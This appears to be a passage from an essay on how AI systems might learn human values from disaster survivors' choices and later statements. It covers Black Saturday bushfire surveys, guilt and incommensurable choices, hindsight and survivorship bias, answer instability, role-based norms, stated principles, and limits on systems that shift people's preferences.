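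Whittaker (2019) reviewed research on later fires in *Ten years after the Black Saturday fires* and found that many residents were still committed to defending their homes, even in the most dangerous conditions and despite major changes in official advice. The answers in 2009 were therefore probably not just a reaction to Black Saturday, though the review does not show that individual residents kept the same view.

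### Guilt without a change of mind

During a flood, a volunteer has a boat with room for one passenger. A boy is on one roof and an old man is on another, and the water will cover both roofs before she can make a second trip. She takes the boy, and the man drowns. A year later she still feels guilty about the man, but she says she would take the boy again.

She stands by her choice, though she regrets its consequences. A learner that treated guilt as a sign of a mistake would wrongly conclude that she now prefers to save the man.

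The learner can even get information from her guilt that it can't get from her choice. In the noisy-rational model, only the gap between the two rewards affects the choice. At β = 1, she saves the boy 73 percent of the time if saving him is worth 101 to her and saving the man is worth 100, and also if saving the boy is worth 1 and saving the man is worth nothing. Her guilt suggests that the man's life mattered to her a great deal, but it is a rough guide because people can also feel guilty about deaths they could not have prevented.

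The volunteer may not have ranked the two lives at all. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother, and found neither option better. One way to test whether such options are equally good is to improve one of them slightly. If the volunteer had been exactly indifferent, a slightly better chance of saving the man would have led her to choose him. If it would have made no difference, the options were incommensurable, meaning that neither was better and they were not equal.

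A reward function can't represent this, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Few philosophers in the field think these choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better, and Wang also rejects that view. If Wang is right, a learner should sometimes record that the volunteer picked the boy without inferring that she ranked him higher.

Her later endorsement does not settle the question. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarizes research showing that people tend to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. The volunteer may have formed her preference only after she acted. Asking afterwards is therefore least reliable for close decisions, which are also the hardest for a learner to interpret.

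### Hindsight, memory and reputation

A man who stayed to defend his house knows whether it survived, and that may affect how he later judges his decision. McLennan, Elliott and Omodei (2012), in *Issues in Community Bushfire Safety*, analyzed 496 interviews with survivors of the Black Saturday fires. About 80 percent of the homes that people actively defended survived, compared with 52 percent of the others, so most defenders were judging a decision that had worked. Yet almost two thirds of those who stayed and defended said that equipment failures, mostly of water or power, had hampered them. A man whose pump failed just after the fire passed might endorse a decision he would have regretted if the pump had failed ten minutes earlier.

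An interviewer can ask people whether their decision was right given what they knew at the time, but they can't forget how it turned out. Those who ran away may also judge themselves too harshly, since calm people tend to underestimate how strong fear is.

People also want to look good. In the questionnaire, 69 percent said they had had a firm plan for a bushfire. Bushfire CRC's *Resident survey*, a summary by the research body behind the study, reports that the plans people described in interviews varied greatly in quality and that much of the planning was last-minute. Some people may have sincerely counted a vague intention as a plan, but claiming a firm one also makes them sound more responsible. Similarly, it is tempting to say "I had no choice" after doing something shameful. A list experiment could help researchers estimate how many survivors pushed past others.

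What people hear after a disaster can influence what they remember. The questionnaire went out eight months after the fires, and by then respondents could have read many news stories about who had died and why. Someone who had read about failed pumps might remember worrying about his own.

Officials can also influence witnesses' accounts. After the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 football supporters, police collected statements from witnesses. *‘No ordinary crowd’* argues that the police readily adopted a story about hooligans and that this story affected how they gathered evidence. *Worlds of evidence* (2021) looks for official language in the statements of two Sheffield residents who said they had been at the match. Studies of wording can show that a statement resembles the police's version of events, but not what the witness would have said without the police. An early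 recording of the witness's own words would be safer evidence.

Survivors may also say they "panicked" when they behaved well, as did the man on Flight 1420 who helped others out of the plane. In the study of 125 survivors, people used the word to mean intense fear, and they most often reported supporting others and trying to save lives. When Ntontis and colleagues asked what "panic" in shops meant during the pandemic, people described empty shelves and uncertainty rather than a loss of control. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* points out that the word is often a judgment made after the event and doesn't explain what happened. If a survivor says "I panicked," the interviewer should ask what the survivor did next.

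### The people who can't answer

Interviews reach only survivors, and on Black Saturday the people who died seem to have acted differently from those who lived. Handmer, O'Neil and Killalea (2010) found evidence in *Review of fatalities in the February 7, 2009, bushfires* that 69 percent of those who died were sheltering rather than fighting the fire when they died. Only 2 percent of the survivors McLennan and colleagues interviewed had sheltered passively. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some of the dead may have fought the fire earlier, but the difference is so large that interviews with survivors are a poor source on the decision to shelter.

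Suppose ten people shelter in their bathrooms and eight die. Even if both survivors say they would do it again, the share of all ten who would say so could be as low as 20 percent. The uncertainty is smaller when a smaller proportion die. If 200 people stay to defend their homes, 20 die, and 78 percent of the survivors would stay again, the share among all 200 is between about 70 and 80 percent.

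Many survivors don't answer surveys either. About three quarters of the households that received the Black Saturday questionnaire did not return it, and Whittaker and colleagues note that those the fires affected most severely may have been among them.

Other evidence can fill part of the gap. A Bushfire CRC study of one of the fires, at Murrindindi, combined interviews with survivors, 15 witness statements and evidence about 38 people who died. Such evidence can show where someone died and perhaps what he had planned to do, but not whether he would have stood by his decision.

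### How often people change their answers

Even without a disaster, people give different answers when asked the same moral question again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six of these appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered to make them harder to recognize.

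On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly every difference favored the same patient. Someone who departs from her usual answer at random 20 percent of the time will contradict herself 32 percent of the time when asked the same question twice.

If survivors' answers were as unstable as people's answers about strangers' kidneys, about 20 percent of those who stayed on Black Saturday would not have said they would stay again, even if all of them usually thought they would. The actual figure was 22 percent. People are probably steadier about a fire they lived through, but a learner should not treat one "no" as a settled judgment.

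People who took longer to choose were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for how hard each choice was. This doesn't show that reflection is useless, since people may take longer because they feel torn, but a few extra seconds evidently did not bring out a fixed answer.

Keswani and colleagues ask which changes in people's answers an AI system should follow. They call a change legitimate if it comes from something like better moral reasoning, and arbitrary if it comes from something like tiredness or inattention. Many participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. Their later answers are the better guide if they had worked out what mattered most to them, but the earlier ones are better if they were getting tired. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers conclude that an AI system learning from people's choices also needs their reasons.

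Suppose a widow says in March that she would stay and defend her house again, and in October that she would leave. If she has since found out how often pumps fail, the learner should follow her October answer. If her neighbors have spent the summer blaming her for her husband's death, she may only be saying what she thinks they want to hear. Asking for her reasons both times would help, although she might not mention the neighbors.

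The study is a limited guide to survivors because it covers days rather than years and the patients were imaginary. The main analysis also excludes about 1,000 of the 1,410 people who started, mostly because they completed too few sessions, and those who stayed may have been unusually careful.

### Following the norms of a role

Some researchers think better interviews would not be enough, because AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should instead follow standards suited to its role. People construct their preferences from their values and the norms around them, and those preferences change over time and between settings, so it is unclear which ones the system should satisfy. A standard for good assistance can guide the system when preferences conflict. For example, a good assistant doesn't assume that someone who wanted something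 in one setting wants it in another, and it helps people make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best.

Developers already do something similar when they ask people to rate a chatbot's answers. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally want it.

An evacuation assistant designed this way would ask whether anyone at home is unable to travel, because that is part of doing the job well. It would not have to work out from old phone records how much a family loves its house. Records of past emergencies would help people write the standard by showing where earlier helpers failed.

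However, people who disagree about values will also disagree about what a good assistant does. Some would want it to press the woman in the hurricane town to leave without her father, and others would find that outrageous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, but a family without a car may have little influence over the result. The assistant still has to find out what this family wants tonight. Role-specific norms therefore reduce the problem of inferring values but don't remove it.

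### Setting principles in advance

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue against training AI systems to match observed human behavior. They prefer that developers state principles openly in advance. One reason is that more data doesn't correct selection bias or account for a cause the data leave out. Another is that people change their behavior in response to the conclusions others draw from it.

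Asking also helps because people are better at recognizing sensible principles than at following them. Most agree that if they prefer tea to coffee and coffee to juice, they should prefer tea to juice. But in experiments they often break this rule, and a system that copied their choices would repeat these mistakes.

Rodemann and colleagues also compare two ways for a language model to choose its next word. One produced text that was statistically closer to human writing. The other scored better on a preset measure of coherence and variety, and human judges found its text more coherent 66 percent of the time. So what people write is not always the best guide to what they like to read, though this is far from showing that the same is true of moral values.

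Developers of an emergency system could adopt the principle that staying behind never counts as agreeing to go without rescue. The system would then follow this principle even if thousands of misleading records suggested that the people who stayed didn't want help.

But somebody has to choose the principles, and consistency alone is not enough, since a person who always prefers money to strangers' lives can be consistent. Officials who believe disaster myths might choose "stop looting first," and the system would then repeat, even without any data, the mistake that New Orleans made after Katrina. Even a purely formal principle can be wrong. If a system requires the volunteer in the boat to rank every pair of options, it may invent a ranking she never had.

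Rodemann and colleagues accept that observation can help people correct a system after its release. Emergency records may be more useful for that than for training. If families without cars still end up stranded when the system follows its principles, the records will show that something is wrong.

### When asking changes the answer

Kanwal and Tran object to treating preferences as if they already exist and only need measuring. People form preferences partly through interaction, including with the person asking. For example, they judge a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. An interviewer who asks "Are you glad you got out?" may therefore hear more approval of leaving than one who asks "Do you wish you had gone back?"

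An AI system that talks to survivors for months could influence them much more. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how such a system may change people. Under one limit, which they call reflective endorsement, a person's dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a set level when she judges it by her preferences at the end of some period.

A system could meet that requirement by changing the person's preferences. Suppose that every week for a year, a relief app tells the man who drove away from the bushfire that leaving his neighbor was right. He may come to agree, but his endorsement would then be evidence of what the app told him. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened with little or no intervention. They also require that the system not make people's factual beliefs less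 accurate.

Someone still has to choose the baseline, the period and the limits. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework can't determine which changes are improvements without further moral judgments. A man who stops blaming himself may have come to see the facts clearly or stopped caring about his neighbor.

A learner that uses survivors' answers should also have a record of when they were asked, how the questions were worded, and what they had heard from the system beforehand, because each of these can influence the answers. Researchers could measure part of this influence by interviewing a random half of the survivors every month and the other half only once, after a year. A difference between the groups' final answers would show how much the earlier interviews had changed people's minds.
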